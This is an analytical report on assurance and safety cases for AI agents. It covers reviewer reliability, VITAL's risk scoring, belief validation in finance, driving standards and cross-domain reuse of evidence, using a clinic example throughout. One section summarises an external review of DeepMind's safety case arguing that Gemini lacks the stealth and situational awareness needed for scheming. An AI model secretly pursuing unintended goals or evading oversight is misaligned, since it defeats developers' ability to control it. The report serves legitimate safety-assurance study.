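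Clymer and colleagues deliberately limited their framework to deployment decisions, but noted that developers could adapt it to decisions about further training. Researchers at the AI Security Institute have also discussed steps during development, though the York critics find the treatment brief. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has a more fundamental objection. He thinks safety cases have bad effects on how people reason, and wants developers to publish reports on risk instead. The York critics answer that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development, so his objection applies to the kind of case they reject.

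*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason older practice may not be enough. Traditional safety cases depend on precise specifications and known ways of failing, but developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training it. This weakens the comparison with aircraft engines, because an engineer can calculate how a thicker blade will behave, while a developer who removes dangerous material from the training data still has to test what the model can do. Evidence about development is therefore useful for AI but can't be relied on as much as in aerospace. The York paper doesn't establish how far it can be relied on, and its own example, a GSN diagram covering deceptive models and weapons of mass destruction, still contains parts that a developer would have to fill in.

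In a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argued that the model can't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. To do so, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and an awareness of its own situation, and tests indicated that Gemini lacked them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by a six-person team under Stephen Barrett, disputes several points in this argument.

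The reviewers first looked for cases of severe harm that had required no stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated 2 billion dollars or more in the UK alone. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out four million orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than 460 million dollars. Only the CrowdStrike case meets the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, a loss above 1 billion dollars, but one case is enough to show that ordinary oversight can let a severely harmful change through. Both were accidents, however, so they don't show how easily a model could cause such harm on purpose.

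The reviewers judged the tests moderate evidence that Gemini lacked the stealth the tasks measured, but weak evidence that it would lack dangerous stealth in use. DeepMind hadn't specified whether the system under review included tools and memory, or which of Google's roughly 185,000 employees might use it. Like the York critics, the reviewers objected that the case relied on tests of the product and had no evidence about the organisation behind it. They still praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument, without which they could not have found these faults.

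### Reusable templates for AI

Lee and colleagues propose templates to make such arguments more consistent. The templates combine three types of claims, five types of arguments and seven types of evidence. For example, an argument can be comparative, causal or based on risk, and evidence can come from experiments, experts or the system's operation. They also add four patterns for common problems in AI: discovering capabilities through testing, judging risk without a known right answer, updating a system continuously, and deciding whether a risk is below a threshold.

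The pattern for judging risk when there is no right answer would suit the clinic's doubtful renewals, on which physicians disagree. The clinic could claim that its agent causes no more harm than its physicians do, but it would then need evidence of the physicians' error rate, which may never have been measured. A template can prompt the author to make this comparison but can't show that it is fair.

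Lee and colleagues illustrate their approach with an AI system that evaluates government tenders. A single case study can show that the templates are usable, but not that the resulting arguments have fewer faults. The categories also overlap by design, so two teams may label the same argument differently.

### How well reviewers find faults

*Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) reports that two safety experts showed low agreement when they rated the quality of defeaters (objections to an assurance case) written by a language model. The paper proposes an automatic classifier to make the ratings more consistent, but more consistent ratings wouldn't show which expert was right.

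*CoDefeater* found ChatGPT promising for identifying known defeaters and suggesting new ones in two case studies. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) cautions that such methods cover a limited range of faults and still depend on human judgement.

Yu and colleagues had four models review four assurance cases under each of the GSN standard's four steps. They ran each review five times with each of three kinds of prompt, for a total of 960 reviews. DeepSeek-R1 identified that the case for the pain-relief pump contained the goal "'Overinfusion' is mitigated" with nothing to support it. But the models described elements that weren't in the cases and missed duplicate labels they had been told to list.

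The models' average scores for each step across the four cases were similar and mostly near the middle of a five-point scale, but the models rarely agreed on individual ratings. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, was negative in nine of twelve comparisons, meaning the models agreed less than they would by chance. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. The study had no complete list of faults, so it can't show how many the models missed. In addition, one person rated all the reviews.

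The clinic could measure this by planting faults in a copy of its case and counting how many each reviewer finds. It could also estimate the number of undiscovered faults from two independent reviews, using a method that biologists use to count animals. If one reviewer finds $n_1$ faults, another finds $n_2$, and $m$ appear on both lists, the estimated total is

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

If one reviewer lists 12 faults, the other lists 10, and 6 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20. The reviewers have found 16 different faults, so about four remain undiscovered. The estimate will be too low if both reviewers overlook the same kinds of fault, which is likely if they trained together or used the same language model.

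### Who should review

The developer knows the system best and should review the case first, but it also has the most to gain from a favourable review. A second team inside the company can correct for some of this bias, as the verifiers in the delivery-vehicle example did by keeping their plan from the developers. However, that team still reports to managers who may want to release the product.

An outside auditor is less exposed to this pressure but has less information. Barrett's team spent about four person-months on DeepMind's case, with little contact with the company. They couldn't see any hazard analysis that DeepMind might have kept internal, so some of the gaps they found may exist only in the published version. With closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents.

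A regulator can refuse permission, which an auditor usually can't. In the traditional arrangement that Yu and colleagues describe, the developer prepares and reviews the assurance case, and a certification authority accepts it if it has no major flaws. The authority may have to find the argument in hundreds of pages, and a tired reviewer may check the presentation instead of the reasoning.

For the clinic, a second internal team could review every change, and an outside auditor could examine the assurance case before physicians stop approving renewals. A regulator would probably make the final decision, since Utah's officials had to waive legal requirements before their own pilot could begin. A language model can help any of these reviewers but can't replace them. As Dykstra points out, an agent's approval makes nobody responsible unless the organisation has assigned that responsibility to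 someone.

An auditor from a separate organisation still isn't independent if their fee or next contract depends on a favourable verdict, if they helped to build the agent, or if they see only the evidence that the developer selects. The auditor needs access to the system and the failed runs, the freedom to choose additional tests, and a right to report concerns to someone who can stop the release. Barrett's team also recommends that reviewers make their own list of possible routes to harm before reading the developer's list, so that they don't repeat its omissions. If a developer has to keep some evidence confidential, it should state that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument, and show it to trusted reviewers under controlled access.

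Legislators have begun to require outside review. In Illinois, SB 315 provides for annual audits in frontier AI from 2028. A yearly audit can be too infrequent for a system like the clinic's, because the provider may replace the model several times between audits. The auditor should therefore also examine how the clinic approves changes, and check a few past updates to see whether the clinic withdrew the affected evidence in time.

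## Validation architectures for single domains and for all domains

The clinic has built its validation one part at a time. It could instead start from a published architecture that already combines the parts. Some of these architectures cover a single domain, such as drug development, finance or driving, and others are said to work in many.

### VITAL, for agents in drug development

Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, describe a framework for agents that help to plan and run clinical trials. The team comes mainly from AstraZeneca, which funded the work, the trial operator IQVIA and the chipmaker NVIDIA. VITAL has four layers:

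1. The team writes down the context of use, including permitted data, prohibited actions and points at which the agent must hand over to a person, and grades the risk.
2. It puts eight kinds of control in place before any testing, such as tool permissions, logging and oversight of suppliers.
3. It tests the agent's behaviour in five areas: planning, tool use, retrieval of information, coordination between agents, and interaction with people.
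4. It documents the results in ten kinds of record, including a plan for revalidation and a register of outside dependencies.

The risk score multiplies the agent's autonomy by three other factors:

$$R = A \times M_{\text{reversibility}} \times M_{\text{transparency}} \times M_{\text{patient}}$$

$A$ runs from 1, for an agent that only looks up information, to 10, for one that changes its own decision rules over time. The multipliers for reversibility and transparency range from 1 to 1.5, and the one for patient impact from 1 to 3. A score below 5 means low risk, and the moderate, high, very high and critical grades begin at 5, 10, 20 and 35.

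Suppose the clinic grades its own agent this way. The agent places orders within set limits, which puts it at level 7. The two-hour hold makes its orders partly reversible (1.25), its recorded trajectories make it transparent (1), and a renewal is direct patient care (3). Multiplying the four numbers gives a score of 26.25, or very high. But VITAL also sets minimum grades, and any agent at level 7 or above that takes part directly in patient care counts as critical, so the clinic's agent is critical.

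A physician's approval has less effect in VITAL than in FDA's draft, where an independent check lowered the model risk, because VITAL grades the agent before considering controls such as approval. The grade depends on what the agent could do if a control failed, so an agent with working credentials for the ordering system stays at level 7 even if its instructions require approval. If the clinic removes those credentials, the agent can only recommend, which is level 5. The score then falls to 15, and the minimum for direct patient care sets the grade at very high.

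The third layer includes a test of the approval step. A physician who sees only the final recommendation can reject an implausible one but can't tell that the agent failed to fetch half of the patient's record. Burugupalli and colleagues consider oversight effective only if the reviewer has enough information, authority and time to prevent the harm. After the July attack on Hugging Face, they also recommend validating the test environment, including its credentials and network routes, as part of the system.

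### How the team derived VITAL, and what it has tested

The team reviewed 113 sources, compared seven groups of regulations and standards, interviewed 18 specialists in early 2026 and refined the result in workshops. The existing rules covered intended use, risk grading and data governance fairly well, but contained much less about tool permissions, limits on autonomy and how to reconstruct what an agent did.

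The interviews can't independently confirm that the risk formula uses the right factors. The specialists described risk as depending on the formula's four factors: autonomy, reversibility, transparency and consequences for patients. But the researchers had put all four in their list of categories before they coded the transcripts.

The team then applied VITAL to four uses and recalculated the scores with smaller multipliers:

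| Use | Autonomy level | Score and grade | With smaller multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing trial sites (real system) | 5.5 | 6.9, moderate | 6.1, moderate |
| Analysing data on diseases and treatments (real system) | 8 | 10.0, high | 8.8, moderate |
| Proposing remedies for slow enrolment (illustrative) | 6 | 11.7, high | 8.0, moderate |
| Comparing trial designs (illustrative) | 9 | 30.4, very high | 17.6, high |

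Three of the four grades fell, including one that had started exactly on the boundary. Two companies could therefore agree on every fact about an agent and still require different amounts of evidence. Burugupalli and colleagues call their multipliers illustrative and encourage each organisation to set its own. They also acknowledge that the factors may interact, since poor transparency matters more when an action is hard to reverse.

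The four applications show how to fill in the framework, but the paper reports no results from the tests it prescribes. The team says VITAL's performance as a validation method is not yet established, and plans to spend 12 to 18 months evaluating three to five systems at AstraZeneca and IQVIA. The proposed measures include whether independent assessors give the same grade, how long a decision takes, and what share of known failures the tests catch. The team also suggests changing a system's configuration without telling assessors whether the change should matter. A good framework would require more evidence only after important changes.

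To use VITAL in another regulated domain, a team would have to replace the patient multiplier and set new thresholds. Burugupalli and colleagues suggest the integrity of financial reporting as one replacement. With a patient multiplier of 1, the shop's agent would score 8.75, a moderate grade, but that score doesn't account for fraud, so the shop would first need its own scale of financial harm.

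### Validating beliefs and decisions separately in finance

*Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (Dixon, 2026) builds a framework for agents that have to infer facts they cannot observe directly. A clinic's agent, for example, has to infer a rash that the patient hasn't mentioned, and an investor has to infer whether the economy is entering a recession. The framework uses a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which an agent receives observations that depend on a hidden state, updates its belief about that state, and acts on the belief.

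The belief is a probability for each possible state. If the state stays the same between observations, Bayes' rule gives the new belief $b'$ in state $s$ after observation $o$:

$$b'(s) = \frac{P(o \mid s)\, b(s)}{\sum_{r} P(o \mid r)\, b(r)}$$

Suppose 10% of the clinic's patients have a side effect. A patient with a side effect mentions a rash 60% of the time, and a patient without one does so 5% of the time. When a patient mentions a rash, the probability of a side effect rises to $0.06 / (0.06 + 0.045)$, or 57%. Dixon's full formula also allows the state to change between observations.

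A standard theorem about these processes is that the best possible agent needs nothing from its history except its current belief. A wrong belief can therefore spoil every later decision, so Dixon validates it separately. His framework has four checks:

- Beliefs should be calibrated, so that states given a probability of 20% occur about 20% of the time.
- Forecasts based on those beliefs should correspond to what happens.
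- Actions should produce more value than those of a simple benchmark strategy.
- The objective, or utility, should reflect what the organisation wants.

An agent at the clinic might renew a harmful drug because it never suspected a side effect, or it might suspect one and renew the drug anyway. Fixing the first error requires asking the patient better questions, while fixing the second requires a better rule for acting on the answers.

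The framework also depends on a sensible list of states. If "crisis" includes both a banking panic and a war, calibration will not separate them.

### The portfolio experiment

Dixon tested the framework on an agent that divided money among seven US shares, a gold fund and a government bond fund. Each month, a language model received market and economic data together with its previous beliefs. It returned probabilities for five states: an AI boom, a soft landing, an inflation shock, a recession and a crisis. A conventional portfolio method turned the resulting forecasts into investments.

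The data ran from June 2024 to June 2026, and the results cover 18 decisions. The paper specifies a one-year history before the first decision, which would have left only about 12 decisions, so some probably used a shorter history.

| Measure | Agent | Equal split among the nine assets |
|---|---|---|
| Annual growth | 15.9% | 23.1% |
| Sharpe ratio (return relative to all volatility) | 1.68 | 1.26 |
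| Sortino ratio (return relative to downside volatility) | 1.35 | 2.47 |
| Utility at the chosen risk aversion | 0.142 | 0.113 |

The agent had the highest Sharpe ratio and utility of the six strategies, and Dixon concludes from this that it made better decisions, but it ranked fifth by Sortino ratio. Two of the benchmarks, the equal split and a strategy that balances risk, have identical results in every column. These two strategies would normally hold different portfolios, so a reviewer should check the code.

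The ranking by utility depends on how much the investor dislikes risk. Utility is the average return minus $\lambda$ times the variance of the return, and Dixon set $\lambda$ at 3.5. With both portfolios unchanged, recalculating from the reported figures gives the equal split the higher utility for any $\lambda$ below about 2. Someone has to choose $\lambda$ before the test, just as the clinic has to decide how many unnecessary handovers it will accept to avoid one harmful order.

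The check on beliefs gave worse results. The agent assigned an average probability of 55% to a crisis, but crises made up only a third of the observed states. It assigned 7% to the AI boom, which occurred 28% of the time. Dixon measures such errors with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probabilities and the outcomes, summed over the states. Lower scores are better. The reported scores add up to 0.957, whereas always assigning 20% to each of the five states would have scored 0.80.

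These results don't support the idea that accurate beliefs explain the agent's performance. An agent that keeps expecting a crisis may simply hold safer assets, which reduces volatility whether or not the crisis comes. A validator who looked only at the Sharpe ratio would have missed this possibility, which is a good argument for Dixon's layered approach. The results don't prove that the agent's beliefs were useless, however, because the sample is very small and the labels for the state of the economy may be wrong. The true state is never observable, so Dixon inferred it afterwards from market returns.

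Dixon says the method applies equally to procurement, cyber defence and research agents, but acknowledges that all the evidence comes from one domain. At the clinic, the states would be medical conditions, and physicians would have to examine patients to find out which beliefs were right.

### The safety case for automated driving

Carmakers can often check their software's inferences against what actually happened. If a car fails to recognise a pedestrian, a recording may show where the pedestrian was. Driving also has a more complete structure for combining evidence, because its standards and regulators call for a safety case.

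UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020, applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires the developer to argue that the vehicle is acceptably safe in its operational design domain, and it provides long lists of hazards and topics that the argument must address. It doesn't set a required mileage or a fixed set of tests. The argument covers maintenance, data, communications and interaction with other road users as well as the driving software. An independent assessor then reviews it.

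The standard uses safety performance indicators to link monitoring to the argument. Suppose the safety case for a robotaxi depends on the car losing track of a pedestrian in at most one of every 10,000 encounters. An indicator tracks how often this happens on the road. If the rate rises to three in 10,000, the developer has to reconsider the claim even if nobody has been hurt. The clinic's case depends on simulated patients revealing symptoms as real ones do, so the clinic could likewise track how many real patients mention a symptom only when the agent asks.

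UN rules combine evidence in a similar way. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane and allow the driver to stop watching the road. The UN's later guidelines for automated driving in general start from a catalogue of scenarios and use five sources of evidence: simulation, track tests, tests on public roads, an audit of the developer, and monitoring in use. These sources compensate for one another's weaknesses. For example, road tests can reveal situations missing from the catalogue. The UN's vehicle regulators have since drafted a broader regulation that also relies on a safety case.

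A national law can set the level of safety that the argument has to establish. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This gives developers a clearer target than "acceptably safe", though they still have to turn it into measurable rates. The clinic has no comparable legal standard for an agent's renewals.

### One assurance problem in several engineering fields

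Some multi-domain frameworks cover domains that are more alike than others. Researchers at the University of Warwick have proposed one for automated transport on land, at sea and in the air. Cars, ships and aircraft all move through physical surroundings that a developer can describe in an operational design domain, so these domains have more in common than retail and healthcare do.

Al-Refai and colleagues cover a wider range with their survey of four engineering fields, from power systems to communication networks. They organise trustworthiness into five dimensions:

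- Safety and constraint satisfaction means staying within physical, legal and operational limits.
- Robustness and reliability concern behaviour when data are missing, tools fail or conditions change.
- Transparency and interpretability allow people to inspect the reasons for an action.
- Accountability and auditability allow them to reconstruct it and assign responsibility.
- Privacy and security complete the list.

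The survey maps these dimensions onto a ten-point workflow that begins with perception and ends with an audit. This helps developers find where a safeguard is missing. For example, the clinic might check its agent's orders carefully but have nothing to keep false information out of the agent's memory.

Al-Refai and colleagues found four gaps in every field. Safety guarantees are missing when conditions change or an attacker intervenes, evaluations lack common standards, developers rarely combine formal verification with runtime monitoring, and human oversight is inadequate. Because the fields share these gaps, Al-Refai and colleagues propose a single graded certification scheme for all of them, similar to those in aviation and carmaking.

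Shared gaps justify looking for a shared method, but they don't show that one solution would fit all four fields. An agent that controls a power grid needs limits on voltage and enough time to react, while one that schedules computing jobs may mainly waste machine time when it fails. Even the established safety grades of different industries, such as aviation and cars, don't correspond exactly, so a common certificate would need a scale of harm that all its users accept.

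### What the mapping study counted

Mirto and colleagues also use five dimensions, but theirs describe what a validator has to establish. The table gives the main subject of each of the 262 papers in their study. The last column leaves out 110 papers they found only through the engineering database IEEE Xplore.

| Dimension | Question | Papers | Without papers found only in IEEE Xplore |
|---|---|---|---|
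| Behavioural | Does the agent do its task competently and consistently? | 105 (40%) | 72 (47%) |
| Safety | Does it stay within acceptable risk? | 61 (23%) | 35 (23%) |
| Multi-agent | Do several agents behave acceptably together? | 47 (18%) | 33 (22%) |
| Regulatory | Can an outsider review the evidence? | 35 (13%) | 6 (4%) |
| Temporal | Does the evidence remain valid after a change? | 14 (5%) | 6 (4%) |

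Behaviour ranks first and validity over time ranks last in both counts, though the second count has a tie. The regulatory share is much less stable because it depends heavily on one database. The search of that database also used some of the taxonomy's own vocabulary, which may have favoured papers that fitted the taxonomy.

Most of the 262 papers (175) used a simulated environment, while 54 used a real one. Another 27 had no environment, and the team did not record one for the remaining six. Nobody independently checked these labels, which describe published studies rather than agents in use.

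One reviewer screened the 4,767 records alone, and nobody rechecked a sample of the rejected ones. A second reviewer independently classified the 262 included papers and agreed with the first on the main dimension for 86% of them. This agreement supports the classification of the papers but not their selection.

The team didn't rate the papers' quality, so a high count doesn't show that a field has good methods. Some patterns also follow from the definitions. Papers that measure an agent's performance count as behavioural, which helps explain why 97 of the 105 behavioural papers contribute benchmarks.

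The share of papers that deal mainly with validity over time is small partly because it fell recently, from seven of 53 before 2025 to seven of 209 since then. Publications on agents grew quickly without a matching increase in work on keeping the evidence current.

### Constructed cases and a research agenda

Mirto and colleagues illustrate their dimensions in medicine, industry and road transport. In the medical case, an agent supports a patient after surgery. It retrieves a kidney test that is 105 minutes old, although the invented policy allows only 60. It classifies her symptom as routine, but classifies it differently when she rewords her description. Then it drafts advice on her medication without alerting staff, fails to record which test result it used, and creates a follow-up task that misses the change of shift.

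Each error corresponds to one of the five dimensions. A check on the age of the data would have stopped the run before the agent gave the dangerous advice. The example shows why a validator needs several kinds of check.

The team says openly that it invented the combinations of errors and chose the thresholds as examples. Each monitor therefore finds a fault that the team placed there, so the cases are not evidence that the same checks work in three domains. The team lists eleven claims behind the cases and marks only one, that language models can give patients unsafe answers, as observed in earlier research.

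The industrial case also shows how little a short run can establish. Two of an agent's 25 recommendations are unsafe, giving an unsafe-action rate of 8%. Even if the recommendations were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 25%. Mirto and colleagues therefore recommend immediately blocking any action that breaks a hard limit, and using the rate to decide when to escalate or revalidate.

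The research agenda has four directions. Developers should write limits on autonomy that a program can check, generate hostile trajectories to test those limits, monitor the agent in use, and keep the evidence in a form an auditor can follow. To connect these, a team has to specify which changes invalidate a claim, which signals are sufficient warning, and how much it must then retest.

The agenda is an interpretation that the counts alone don't establish. A neglected subject may need more research, or engineers elsewhere may already have suitable methods under another name. For agents, the first seems more likely because older monitoring methods usually assume a fixed prediction task, not a system that changes its tools and memory.

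### Eleven metrics for any task

Developers can also claim that a framework is general because it measures every agent in the same way. *Towards Outcome-Oriented, Task-Agnostic Evaluation of AI Agents* (AlShikh, Ali and colleagues, 2025) proposes eleven metrics for all agents, including the share of goals completed, the share of steps completed without human help, tool use, and business value per dollar spent. The team works at Writer, a company that sells AI software to businesses.

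One study reports results for four types of agent in health care, finance, marketing, law and customer service. A hybrid agent that combined reasoning with tools completed 88.8% of its goals, the highest rate of the four. Law and finance seemed to be the hardest domains for all four.

AlShikh and colleagues simulated these results without running any agents on the tasks. They assigned each type of agent an average performance and a spread, based on the literature and expert advice, adjusted them for the difficulty of each domain, and generated 3,000 outcomes at random. The hybrid agent's lead and the difficulty of law therefore come from numbers they chose. A statistical test on such data can recover those choices but can't show whether they are right. The researchers acknowledge that they still need to validate the framework with real agents and human evaluators.

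Their formulas are real proposals, however, and the clinic can examine them without an experiment. The autonomy index is

$$\text{autonomy} = 1 - \frac{\text{human interventions}}{\text{steps in the task}}$$

Required approvals count as interventions in the index, so an agent that sends a patient with a rash to a physician scores lower than one that renews the drug without asking. Dividing the same task into smaller steps also raises the index. One intervention gives 0.80 if the task has five steps and 0.98 if it has 50.

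The measure of resilience has a more basic flaw. It divides the number of tasks in which the agent made and corrected an error by the total number of multi-step tasks, so an agent that never makes an error scores zero. Dividing by the number of tasks in which something went wrong would fix this.

None of the eleven metrics measures safety, which the team leaves to future work. Even the general metrics depend on domain experts to define success, identify the right tool for each step and rate the result. A 90% completion rate can therefore mean different things in the shop and the clinic, even though it is calculated the same way.

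### The architectures compared by part

The table compares these proposals on each part of a validation architecture. It leaves out the Warwick framework, whose domains resemble the one in the driving column.

| Part | Drug trials (VITAL) | Finance | Driving | Engineering survey | Mapping study | Eleven metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Context of use; ten levels of autonomy | Hidden states; investor's objective | Operational design domain | Operating limits; graded certification | Checkable limits on autonomy | Goal set by the task's owner |
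| Test environment | Scenarios, past cases, attacks | Past market data | Simulator, track, public roads | Each field's simulators and testbeds | Hostile trajectories | Generated outcomes |
| Oracle | Reference results and experts | Later market returns | Criteria that the developer has to justify | Each field's constraints | Rules over the trajectory | Experts' labels and ratings |
| Statistics | Repeated runs; tolerances for each use | Calibration and sensitivity tests | Risk targets and exposure data | Metrics such as goal drift | Metrics such as the unsafe-action rate | Rates and averages |
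| Runtime monitor | Logs, alerts, a way to stop a run | Not developed | Detection of leaving the domain; performance indicators | Monitors and fallbacks | Monitors that also update the evidence | The same metrics, tracked in use |
| Argument | Ten kinds of record | List of model risks | Safety case | Audit trail | Evidence ready for an auditor | None |
| Revalidation | Listed triggers | Model updates named as a risk | Revision of the safety case | Records of versions | Expiry conditions for evidence | None |
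| Support for generality | None yet | One experiment in one domain | Practice with vehicles | Literature from four fields | Constructed cases in three domains | Simulated data for five domains |

Every architecture has a statement of purpose, a source of test cases and a way to judge results. Most also include monitoring and some record for a reviewer. The finance framework and the eleven metrics provide the least guidance on what to do after a change, also the subject with the fewest papers in the mapping study.

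This agreement is weaker evidence than six independent findings would be, because VITAL, the engineering survey and the mapping study all draw on the EU's AI Act and on established safety or quality standards. They may share a part because agents need it, or because their sources already contained it.

Each column depends on domain knowledge for many of the same decisions. Someone has to decide which outcomes are acceptable, how serious each failure is, which cases are realistic and what the agent should do when it has to stop. In finance, an expert also has to choose the hidden states, and in driving, an engineer has to define a safe manoeuvre for a car that leaves its operating domain. A general framework can list these decisions, but the clinic still has to make them.

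The proposals that cover more domains are also less specific. VITAL specifies which records a drug company should keep and which changes require new tests. The engineering survey offers dimensions that a power company and a robot maker can both use, but each has to turn them into its own limits and tests. Although VITAL was written for trials, it is probably the most useful starting point for the clinic because it already treats harm to patients separately from autonomy.

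None of these studies tested its claim of generality. A direct test would have independent teams apply one architecture to agents in two unrelated domains, with known faults planted in each, and count how many faults they found. It would also record how much of the architecture each team had to rewrite. VITAL's planned evaluation comes closest, since it would measure agreement between assessors and the share of known failures they catch. But its first two organisations both work in drug development, so even an excellent result wouldn't show whether the method catches refund fraud at the shop.

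## Rules for reusing evidence in another domain

Safety engineers were moving products between domains long before AI agents existed. A company that has spent years testing a computer for trains would like to sell it for aircraft without repeating all the tests, so it needs to know which results still apply. Engineers have developed rules for deciding this, and the clinic can try applying them to the shop's evidence.

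### Mapping one standard onto another

OPENCOSS, a European project, developed a method for comparing standards in the car, railway and aviation industries. Engineers first divide each standard into the same types of parts, such as requirements, activities, roles, techniques and documents. They then link the parts of one standard to those of another and mark each link as equivalent, partially equivalent or "no map", as de la Vara, Ruiz and colleagues describe in *Model-Based Specification of Safety Compliance Needs for Critical Systems* (2016). If the gaps weren't marked, a team could assume that an old document covers a new requirement. NIST's *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (2024) describes an approach to the same task for cybersecurity and privacy documents.

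The OPENCOSS team checked its scheme against 37 standards, in fields from health care to oil and gas. One vocabulary can apparently describe them all, but the same word can still mean different things in different standards. Attwood (2013), in *The role of the safety-case lexicon in cross-domain translation*, gives the example of a software monitor that detects whether an aircraft's landing gear has come down, which a carmaker reuses to detect brakes that fail to operate. Under the US military standard used for the aircraft, a hazard is any condition that can injure people or damage property or the environment, whereas under ISO 26262, the standard for cars, a hazard has to result from a malfunction. The original claim that engineers have dealt with every hazard therefore refers to a different list of hazards from the one the carmaker needs. Attwood concludes that "push-button reuse" of a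 safety argument isn't possible, and questions whether it would be desirable.

The clinic would have this problem with the word "duplicate". In the shop, a duplicate is a second refund for the same item, and a program can find it by comparing order numbers. At the clinic, a duplicate can also be a second drug with the same active ingredient under another brand name. The shop's tests for duplicates therefore cover only part of what the clinic needs.

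### A railway computer in an aircraft

Ruiz, Larrucea and colleagues (2015), in *An Industrial Experience in Cross Domain Assurance Projects*, applied the method to an execution platform, a computing unit with its operating system. Its developers had built it for trains under the railway software standard EN 50128, and it had to comply with DO-178C for use in aircraft. The team set three criteria for reuse: the old development process must be usable in the new domain, the design details must be available, and the component's intended function must carry over.

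A platform meets the last criterion fairly easily, because its function in either vehicle is to run other programs. The shop's agent does not meet it, because approving refunds and renewing prescriptions are different functions. The clinic also lacks access to the rented model's design details, which is another obstacle to reusing the evidence.

When the team compared the railway standard EN 50128 with the aviation standard DO-178C, 27.75% of the items matched fully, 53% matched partially and 19.23% had no match. Evidence for a full match could count towards compliance in aviation. For everything else, the team had to identify what was missing and list the additional work. This was difficult partly because EN 50128 mainly prescribes features of the product, while DO-178C prescribes the process of developing it. A railway test report may show that the software works without showing that its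 developers followed the steps aviation requires.

The railway rules on roles and responsibilities had no equivalent in aviation. The maintenance rules had no equivalent in DO-178C, but a separate aircraft requirement on continued airworthiness has a similar objective. DO-178C also lacked rules on validation, because aviation engineers validate the aircraft or system as a whole under another standard. When a rule has no equivalent in the new domain's standard, the domain may therefore cover the subject elsewhere, so the team has to search beyond the two documents it is comparing.

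Ruiz and her colleagues report effort savings of about 27%, and of 54.4% with their approach in use. The 54.4% can't apply to the whole project, because they estimate that their approach could improve only 41.5% of the assurance and certification effort. Saving 54.4% of that part would reduce the total effort by about 23%. Ruiz, Juez and colleagues (2017) developed the approach further in *Reuse of safety certification artefacts across standards and domains* and concluded from a case study with practitioners that it can reduce the cost of certification. But this study also concerned an execution platform moving from trains to aircraft, and OPENCOSS funded it, so it doesn't independently confirm the earlier findings.

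The percentages also don't measure how safe the platform is in an aircraft, because they give every item equal weight, and one missing test may matter more than a hundred matching documents. Zeller and colleagues found a similar limit when they outlined an assurance process for several industries. More than half of its eight steps are generic, but each industry's standard determines how engineers verify and validate the software.

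Certification authorities approve complete systems, so a component's earlier approval is never sufficient on its own. In *A Harmonized Compositional Assurance Approach for Safety-Critical Systems*, Ruiz López proposes that suppliers attach an "assurance contract" to each component. The contract lists the component's guarantees and the assumptions about its surroundings on which they depend, and the new user checks that those assumptions hold. For example, the contract for a shop's login component might guarantee that nobody can open another customer's account, assuming that each person has their own email address. A clinic reusing the component could not rely on that guarantee if some patients, such as an elderly couple, shared an address.

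### From cars to spacecraft

Space companies would like to use car processors, which are cheap because manufacturers make them in large numbers. According to the proposal for a study funded by the European Space Agency (ESA), no equivalence had been established between the car and space standards for such processors. The resulting project, ASIL2ECSS, ran from November 2021 to December 2023 and compared the two sets of standards.

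*Mapping of Automotive and Space Standards* (Kosmidis, 2023) reports that the two domains' software standards are fairly close, but a space company would have to repeat the verification with independent staff. For the most critical category of software, it would also have to measure how much of the compiled code its tests exercise.

The hardware needs more new work. ISO 26262 covers functional safety and leaves environmental stress to other car standards, whose radiation tests are less strict and focus on different sources, such as neutrons. A car chip therefore needs new radiation tests before it goes into space, even if it has a long safety record on the road. Kosmidis still considers a chip that meets both kinds of car standard a good candidate for missions up to class III in ESA's classification. The map is useful because it separates the work a company has to repeat from the work it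 has to do for the first time.

### A vacuum cleaner as a stand-in for a car

Sometimes the old evidence comes from a system that engineers chose for the purpose. Laplante, DeFranco and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy Validation and Verification for Critical AI Systems*, a NIST white paper, propose testing a less critical "proxy" when tests of the real system would be too dangerous or expensive. Their method has five phases:

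1. Engineers assess how critical the real system is.
2. They look for proxies that resemble it in environment, purpose, operation, algorithms and development techniques.
3. They run ordinary scenarios on the proxies and the real system to check the resemblance.
4. They write misuse cases for each proxy, such as a failed camera or a hacked algorithm, and rank them by risk.
5. They test the proxies on those cases.

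In the paper's example, the real system is an autonomous vehicle, and engineers want to test how it avoids obstacles. The paper describes it and two proxies as follows:

| | Autonomous vehicle | Robot weed killer | Robot vacuum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Land | Land | Land |
| Purpose | Reasoning, learning, planning, services | The same | The same |
| Moves | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mission | All five listed types | All five | All five |
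| Financial consequences (0 to 9) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Social consequences (0 to 9) | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Human risk (0 to 9) | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Algorithm | KMP | KMP | KMP |
| Programming language | Java | Java | Java |

The vacuum matches the vehicle on eight of the nine entries, but the table leaves out most of what makes avoiding obstacles hard for a car, including speed, weight, weather and the behaviour of other drivers. The entry "land" covers both a carpet and a motorway. A vacuum moving at 0.3 metres per second can stop within about five centimetres, while a car in traffic needs many metres. The vacuum can also detect a chair by bumping into it.

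Some of the scores are also hard to believe. The paper gives the vacuum the highest possible score for human risk, although the method requires a less critical stand-in. It scores a car crash as having no financial consequences. The table doesn't support the paper's ranking of the weed killer as more critical than the vacuum, because their entries are identical.

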